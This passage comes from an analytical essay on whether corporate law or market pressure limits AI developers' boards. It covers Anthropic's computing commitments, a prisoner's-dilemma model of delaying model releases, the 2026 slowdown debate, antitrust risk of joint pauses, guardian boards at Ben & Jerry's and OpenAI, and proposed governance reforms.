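Anthropic's computing commitments show how spending can limit a board's later choices. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书* (2026), calculates from the prospectus that the company will spend more than $530 billion on computing over the next eight to ten years. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure averages between $53 billion and $66 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. If the directors decided to stop training, the company would still owe most of this money.

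This would not force Anthropic to abandon a short pause. Its cash of about $132 billion would cover roughly two years of average computing costs even if it sold nothing, and it would keep earning money from its existing models while it paused. Pressure would build if customers moved to competitors' newer models and investors lost interest in supplying more capital. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could wait longer because most of their revenue comes from other businesses.

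Suppliers can put pressure on a board more quickly. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Anthropic has spread this risk across several suppliers. Its agreements are worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, which together make up about half of the $530 billion. Some of its partners also own Class N shares, but these carry no votes, so partners' influence comes mainly from their contracts.

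One of Anthropic's suppliers is also a direct competitor. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If Elon Musk disliked a decision by Anthropic's board, he could take away a large source of its computing power within three months, though SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in revenue. The cancellation right could also make a slowdown easier, because Anthropic could end this spending if it needed less capacity.

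### Rivals who take the business

A company that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival that releases one. The rival's release also makes the delay less effective at preventing a disaster, so the loss is harder to accept.

Suppose two developers are each worth $1,000 billion, and a disaster caused by either one would destroy both. Delaying a model costs a developer $10 billion. If it delays alone, it also loses $20 billion of business to its rival. If one developer delays, the chance of disaster falls by 0.5 percentage points, which is worth $5 billion to each. If both delay, the chance falls by 1.5 points, which is worth $15 billion to each. The table shows the first developer's gain or loss compared with both releasing now.

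| First developer | Rival delays | Rival releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delays | Gains $5 billion | Loses $25 billion |
| Releases | Gains $25 billion | No change |

The first developer does better by releasing, whatever the rival does, and the rival has the same payoffs. Both therefore release, although each would be $5 billion richer if both delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Changing the directors' duties would not remove the dilemma unless the directors could accept the $25 billion loss and the company could survive it.

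The dilemma is weaker if customers prefer the more careful company, or if each developer expects the other to follow its example. Amodei relies on both possibilities in his "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and others copy it to attract customers and staff. This seems most likely to work for cheap, visible practices. A long delay is expensive, and a rival can profit from it by not delaying.

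### The slowdown debate of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) blamed "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" for making AI's dangers worse. He argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His plan had three parts: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the United States would seek cooperation with China. Anthropic committed immediately to only the first part.

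The leaders of Anthropic's main rivals responded the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. Postponing a share sale is a more costly signal than an endorsement, although a company may have several reasons for it.

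President Trump was much less enthusiastic. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen. He also wanted to preserve America's lead over China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Sacks wanted product liability to discipline developers, with no system of government approval. By the end of September, however, the White House had produced a voluntary accord that encouraged outside evaluation across the industry.

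Amodei's November sequel proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and broader control of the pace of progress. He rejected Sacks's view that liability would be enough and argued for adding regulation. Amodei has the better argument about the largest risks, because a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

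Anthropic has not offered to slow down alone. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company commits to embedded evaluators in its prospectus but considers the other measures useful only if the whole industry adopts them. He also says that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. The employees' statement called for governments to be able to slow a very similar activity.

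In September, before Anthropic filed the prospectus, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. His evidence was that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei maintains in his second *Pacing the Frontier* essay that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes does not.

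Anthropic's directors may legally put public safety ahead of some profit, so a duty to maximise profit cannot explain their refusal to slow down unilaterally. Competition can explain it in two ways. The directors may fear losing money, or they may believe that a unilateral slowdown would not make the world safer because rivals would press ahead. Only the fear of losing money is a commercial limit on restraint, since a charity that held the same belief about rivals would have the same reason not to slow down.

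### Antitrust limits on joint restraint

Rivals could escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to delay together, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. A promise to protect the public is not a general defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to let them ban competitive bidding. It held that courts may not accept the argument that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already chosen competition.

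Amodei said that companies would need a government waiver to coordinate their pace of development. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one before acting. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in federal court in California. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* from the companies' public statements. Amodei's request for a waiver is now part of the case against his company. The writer Amee Vanderpool summarises the alleged harm as customers getting less for their paid AI subscriptions.

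The plaintiffs need to prove an agreement. Competitors may lawfully make similar choices after watching one another, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint alleging only similar behaviour cannot proceed. Public endorsements on the same day help the plaintiffs, but supporting an idea is not a promise to delay a particular model, so the legal risk depends on what the companies do.

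| What the companies do | Likely antitrust risk |
| --- | --- |
| One developer delays a model on its own | None |
| Others see the announcement and separately decide to delay | Low, unless there is evidence of a deal |
| Developers write a common safety test that each may apply as it chooses | Moderate; a court would weigh its benefits against its effects on competition |
| Developers agree on a maximum pace of progress or a release date | High |
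| Developers jointly ask Congress to impose a speed limit | Very low, because the law protects lobbying |

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion is reasonable because developers could use a general exemption to fix prices. But even if the companies' motives are suspect, an agreement on pace could still be illegal without an exemption. A narrow exemption, limited to specified tests and supervised by a public authority, would address much of this concern.

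An American waiver would not settle whether an agreement is lawful abroad. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, observes that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for an equivalent. They must generally judge an agreement's legality themselves, and may be fined if they are wrong.

Antitrust law also affects directors' duties because directors may not knowingly break the law, even for a good cause. A board's lawyers might therefore advise it to withdraw from a joint pause that they considered clearly illegal.

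### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to drop its limits on military use is the best evidence that companies do not always yield to market pressure. Anthropic risked losing the Pentagon and other customers. OpenAI had the chance to take the work and negotiated its own terms with the Pentagon. Anyone who thought capital and competitors decide everything would have expected Anthropic to give in.

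Observers disagree about why it did not. In the abstract of *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, published on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt compares Anthropic with OpenAI, which had more elaborate protections for its mission but did not visibly resist the government. He attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form". In his view, OpenAI's use of the public benefit form can even protect decisions that favour profit over its original mission.

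In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg give more credit to the structures of Anthropic and OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation has a claim on profits and has committed $25 billion to causes such as health research, while Anthropic's trust has no such claim. OpenAI's leaders can therefore present a military contract as a way to pay for good works, whereas Anthropic's leaders must defend one as consistent with safe AI.

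Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors' basic legal duty cannot explain why they acted differently. Eldar and Ørberg's explanation could still hold, because it concerns who controls the company and who receives its profits. But it is hard to separate from Goldblatt's, since Anthropic's founders designed the company's structure and also lead it. People willing to refuse the Pentagon might also have been more likely to create a trust without a financial stake.

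Anthropic could also afford the refusal, since its revenue kept growing during the dispute. The company did not know this would happen when it refused, so the decision still shows that it was willing to accept commercial risk, but not that it would have held out if most of its customers or engineers had been leaving.

### How the law creates market pressure

Legal rules give employees, investors and suppliers some of their power over a board. California refuses to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so OpenAI's staff could threaten to move to Microsoft together. If they had been required to wait a year before doing similar work, the directors would have had much more time. Microsoft also had contractual rights to OpenAI's technology, which made its offer to continue the work more credible.

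Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic have a similar need for capital, but its effect on their boards depends on who holds the votes. A falling share price frightens directors most when shareholders can replace them, which depends on corporate law. Unhappy investors could elect a new board at Microsoft, but at Meta they would need Mark Zuckerberg's votes. According to its prospectus, Anthropic planned to issue its employees Class E stock, which can vote on a few matters but has no claim on profits.

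Treating law and markets as separate limits, and asking only which one a board reaches first, is therefore misleading. Directors' duties seem to matter less in these cases than rules about voting, employment, contracts and competition. A reform that changed only what directors must aim for would leave those rules in place.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

At ordinary corporations, fear of shareholder lawsuits and fear of competitors may each lead a board to release the same model. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing companies or periods in which one pressure changed and the other did not.

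| Comparison | If directors' duties are the main limit | If markets are the main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public benefit and ordinary corporations with similar products and funding | The public benefit corporations hold back more | Both behave alike |
| One company before and after its technical lead shrinks | Little change | Less restraint after the lead shrinks |
| One company before and after it changes its legal form | Restraint changes with the form | Little change |
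| Private board papers about a rejected pause | Advice that a pause would breach the directors' duties | Forecasts of lost customers, staff or funding |

xAI offers a version of the third comparison, because it stopped being a public benefit corporation in 2024 while Musk remained in charge. But its models, funding and competitors were changing quickly at the same time, so any change in its behaviour would be hard to attribute to its legal form.

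Board papers would be more direct evidence of directors' reasons, particularly drafts and messages that the directors did not expect anyone else to read. But even these can mislead. A director who wants to release a model for commercial reasons may say that the law left no choice because that sounds more respectable, and a lawyer may write the minutes to support that account. The most informative case would be a board that wanted to pause, received clear advice that it lawfully could, and then had to decide whether to do so.

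## Whether changing corporate purpose law would help

A legislature could remove some of the doubt about directors' duties by permitting or requiring directors of ordinary corporations to protect the public even when doing so hurts shareholders. Delaware already allows this at companies that choose to become public benefit corporations. A general reform would extend it to companies such as Alphabet and Meta, which have not made that choice.

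### The case for wider duties

Widening directors' duties would most clearly help a board that withholds a model and admits that shareholders will never gain from the decision. Stout and Strine disagree about whether that is lawful today. With a wider duty, the directors could record their real reason in the minutes and tell regulators and rival developers that they thought the model was dangerous.

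If Hart and Zingales are right that boards misjudge what the law requires, reform might also change decisions that no court would review. Company lawyers explain directors' duties to new directors, so boards would soon learn about a new statute. An executive who wanted an early release would have to defend it on its merits, because he could no longer end an argument with the safety staff by saying that the company owed it to shareholders.

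A board in a hurry to release a new model might easily justify doing so under a broader corporate purpose. The model may help patients, customers and employees, so the board could say it was serving these groups, and a court would defer to it as readily as to a cautious board.

### Directors' incentives

The value of a wider duty therefore depends on how directors would use the extra freedom. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) predict that directors would keep serving shareholders. The two law professors want companies to treat other groups better, but think corporate leaders have strong reasons not to do so at shareholders' expense.

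Their evidence includes the pay of chief executives at 20 companies represented on the board of the Business Roundtable. In 2018 an average of 91% of that pay depended on performance, which the companies measured mainly by profits and share prices. Only three companies tied any of the bonus to a measured result for a group other than shareholders. Marriott, for example, gave employee satisfaction a weight of 1% and guest satisfaction 2%. Chief executives are also more likely to lose their jobs when the share price does badly, and those who then find another executive post usually get a worse one.

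Companies could tie executives' pay to how the company affects other groups, but they would have to measure those effects and decide how much each group counts. Executives would have some influence over these choices and could favour targets they expected to meet anyway. An AI developer, for instance, could count the safety tests it completed but not the disasters it prevented. Giving other groups votes would also be hard, because although employees could elect a director, a company could not hold an election among everyone a future model might harm.

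Bebchuk and Tallarita also expect reform to do damage. Shareholders can at least replace directors who perform badly. A wider duty would give those directors a new defence without making them answer to anyone else, because its supporters seldom propose to let other groups vote or sue. Directors might sell the company to whichever buyer promised to keep them in their jobs, and justify the sale by saying that this buyer would treat employees better. Berle raised a similar objection in 1932.

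The other harm they foresee is weaker demand for regulation. Five large environmental organisations have combined budgets of more than $500 million a year and employ more than 2,000 people. If these organisations came to expect companies to cut emissions voluntarily, they might spend more of that money on persuading executives and less on campaigning for laws. Politicians would also have an excuse to delay regulation. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) suggested in a newspaper article about the Business Roundtable that some business leaders may adopt the language of stakeholder theory partly for this reason.

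The recent history of AI gives little support to the prediction that corporate commitments to benefit society will discourage regulation. California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws even though OpenAI and Anthropic had already committed to benefiting humanity, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for more legislation. Legislators might have gone further without those commitments, but nobody has shown that they would have.

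### Sales under constituency statutes

More than thirty states have already tried a version of the reform by adopting constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers, suppliers and communities when deciding whether to sell a company. Some of these statutes also cover other decisions. Delaware never adopted one. The states that did acted in the 1980s and 1990s, when hostile takeovers were common and managers lobbied for the statutes to protect themselves from hostile bidders.

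*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) studied how directors used this freedom when selling their companies to private equity firms. These firms buy companies to earn a financial return and often cut jobs to do it, so directors who cared about employees had good reason to ask for protections for them. The study covered 110 acquisitions of sizeable public companies between 2000 and 2019, each governed by the law of one of 17 states with constituency statutes. Its data included the terms of each sale and the history of the negotiations.

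Directors bargained hard, and shareholders received sizeable premiums. Executives and directors made money on their own shares, and many also received extra payments or a promise of continued employment. Other groups got almost nothing. In an earlier summary of the research, based on 105 acquisitions in 18 states, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2020) reported that directors had negotiated no limits on layoffs in 95% of cases. Employees could not enforce the limits in the few agreements that had them. A few buyers made vague promises to keep a headquarters in place or continue some local philanthropy, but the people who stood to benefit could not enforce those either.

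The researchers considered other explanations, including that directors were unsure what the statutes allowed, worried that courts would apply *Revlon* anyway, or feared that shareholders would reject a deal that gave money to other people. Colin Mayer of Oxford suggested in a debate that boardroom norms had favoured shareholders during those years. But corporate leaders had begun to talk much more about stakeholders by the time of the latest sales in the sample, and stakeholders still got no more from those sales than from earlier ones. The researchers concluded that directors' incentives were the most plausible cause.

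The sample contains only companies that private equity firms bought, so it would exclude any board that used the statutes to turn every buyer away and protect its employees. The results are still strong evidence about boards that decide to sell, and Twitter's directors behaved in much the same way under Delaware law.

### The Business Roundtable's signatories

The Business Roundtable's 2019 statement did not change the law, but it gave companies a public reason to change their behaviour. Bebchuk and Tallarita surveyed the signatories and found that most chief executives had not asked their boards to approve the statement, before or after signing it. They inferred that the executives did not expect the statement to require major changes.

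Almost 100 of the companies updated their corporate governance guidelines by the end of 2020. In *'Stakeholder Capitalism' a Sham?*, Stuttaford quotes Bebchuk and Tallarita's finding that these updates generally did not raise the status of stakeholders, and that most reaffirmed shareholder primacy. No company linked its directors' pay to stakeholders' interests.

Guidelines are an imperfect measure of how a company treats people, and sixteen months is a short time. The law may also have discouraged bolder changes. According to *BRT's Stakeholder Capitalism* (2020), about 70% of the American companies that joined are incorporated in Delaware, where a cautious lawyer would advise against giving employees equal standing with shareholders. A supporter of reform could therefore cite the same finding as evidence that the law holds companies back. The constituency statutes are a better test, because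 directors still did not bargain for employees after those statutes changed the law.

Neither body of evidence shows how directors would respond to a small chance of catastrophe. Unlike layoffs after a sale, an AI disaster could ruin the company and kill the directors' own families, so even selfish directors have some reason to prevent one. But its possible victims are anonymous, whereas a board that approves layoffs knows who will suffer. Directors who want to release a model can persuade themselves that no one will be harmed.

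### Guardians who do too much

If directors who depend on investors will not use their discretion, founders or legislators could give the decision to people whom investors cannot remove. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls such people "guardians". Most critics have warned that guardians will give way to founders, investors and staff, and so do too little. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much.

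Fried and Reiter reason that because nobody can measure how far a company benefits humanity, the company cannot reward guardians for success and investors cannot dismiss them for failure. Guardians may then both harm investors and defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They found only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicted with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

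When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the Vermont ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the two companies agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have a board of eleven. Unilever filled two seats, and the other nine directors chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for protecting the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

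For two decades Unilever and Ben & Jerry's settled their disputes privately. The Ben & Jerry's board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. In July 2021, despite Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop sales in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, New York's fund said it would sell its $111 million of shares, and Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value.

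In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by the licensee, Avi Zinger, by giving him the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The Ben & Jerry's directors' attempt to end those sales had instead made them permanent. The directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, and the new company set a term limit that removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned, and the former directors are challenging the changes in court.

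Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The directors put the investors' whole stake at risk by dismissing Sam Altman. Fried and Reiter believe safety concerns were part of the reason. Altman returned and most of the directors left. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the company's more safety-minded leaders, later left to start competing companies.

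Fried and Reiter think the same danger remains under OpenAI's current structure. On safety and security issues, the company's charter requires directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can also halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on these protections. Fried and Reiter doubt that the current directors will cause another crisis soon, partly because engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere. They worry more about successors whom nobody can yet predict, as at Ben & Jerry's.

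### A sample of three

Only two of the three companies had guardians whom investors could not remove. Both got into serious trouble, but two cases are very little evidence. If each had a one in four chance of failing, both would still fail one time in sixteen. Fried and Reiter also do not compare guardians with ordinary boards, which can fail badly too. BP's shareholders could replace its directors, for example, but that did not prevent the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

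The damage in the two cases is also hard to attribute. Unilever published disappointing results around when the boycott was announced, so the boycott cannot explain the whole $10 billion. OpenAI's investors came close to disaster but were soon richer than before. If WilmerHale was right that the directors did not act over product safety, the case is a poor test of what safety guardians do. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts he describes.

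The Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI boards both lost because somebody else controlled what they needed. Unilever could transfer the rights to the ice cream, and OpenAI's employees could leave for Microsoft. Fried and Reiter blame the failures on guardians having too much power, but a more powerful board might have achieved its aim, at whatever cost to investors. The Ben & Jerry's directors won some concessions in a 2022 settlement, including $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, although they later accused Unilever of breaking its promises.

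The argument is more persuasive about the risk that guardians will choose their own cause. Fried and Reiter contend that the boycott had little to do with the company's historical mission, which centred on causes such as sustainable farming and charitable giving. The trustees of an AI company could likewise start with a narrow concern about disasters and end up in a dispute that most supporters of AI safety would consider irrelevant, and investors would have no simple way to stop them.

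### Anthropic's kill switch

Anthropic's arrangement gives investors a way to do so, because a supermajority of shareholders can amend the terms of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, and could presumably use this power to dismiss them. Anthropic's advisers call this power a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, six months before Anthropic's shares began trading, the company had not disclosed the required percentage, but its advisers had said it would rise over time.

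Fried and Reiter think this makes a crisis like the one at Ben & Jerry's much less likely, but accept that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They do not claim to know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis so far. The company is young, its leaders may get on well, and investors may have had no reason to threaten the trustees.

They expect investors not to use the switch when humanity really is in danger, either because the investors agree or because they fear public criticism. That assumes investors will recognise the danger. In a real dispute, the trustees' directors would probably say that a model was too risky, and other directors would disagree. Investors who stood to lose billions from a delay would find it easier to believe the other directors.

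If the required supermajority in such a dispute includes the founders' Class F share, outside investors could not reach it without the founders' votes. The switch would then protect investors only from trustees whom the founders also wanted to remove.

### Narrower reforms

More limited proposals avoid some of these problems because each deals with a particular obstacle to restraint.

| Reform | Obstacle it removes | Obstacle it leaves |
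| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory safety committee | Directors who never hear about a danger | Directors who hear about it and release the model anyway |
| Safe harbour for documented safety decisions | Fear of a lawsuit over lost profit | Investors' votes, the need for money and rivals |
| Liability for harm | Damage that a company can leave others to pay for | Damage greater than the company can pay for |
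| Regulation of every developer | Rivals who profit by releasing first | Regulators who misjudge the risk, and developers abroad |

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) studies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and proposes that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. The committee would give safety staff a regular way to reach the directors, and its records would make warnings harder to ignore. But a law that covered only start-ups would miss Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and founders could avoid one state's rule by incorporating in another. The committee's powers would matter most. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but Massey Energy also had a safety committee, and it did not prevent the explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch mine.

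A legislature could give directors who delay an AI model a safe harbour, which is a rule that protects people from liability if they follow specified steps. Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations offers a possible standard. When a director balances shareholders' financial interests against other interests, the statute treats the decision as lawful if the director was informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The legislature could apply the same standard to an ordinary corporation's decision to delay a model, provided that the board recorded the test results, took independent advice and set a date to review the decision.

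The business judgment rule already protects most boards that would qualify for the safe harbour. The safe harbour would mainly help directors who expect a decision not to benefit the company, since they could say so without inviting a lawsuit. It should cover only decisions to delay or restrict a model. If it also covered releases, a board could commission a reassuring report and use it as a defence after a reckless launch.

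Liability and regulation can make caution profitable, so directors need not choose between safety and shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita prefer this approach, with carbon taxes as one example. The earlier prisoner's dilemma between two developers shows how large the incentive might have to be. Suppose a regulator now fines any developer that does not wait.

| What the rival does | First developer delays | First developer releases | Fine needed to make delay more profitable |
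| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delays | Gains $5 billion | Gains $25 billion | More than $20 billion |
| Releases | Loses $25 billion | No change | More than $25 billion |

A fine of more than $25 billion would therefore lead both companies to delay, even if their directors cared only about profit. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is far too small to have this effect. A regulator that could block releases would not need such a large fine, but it would have to know which models to block, and it could not stop a developer in another country from releasing one.

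Directors of an ordinary corporation could comply with such a regulator without a wider duty, because they must already obey the law even when it costs shareholders money.
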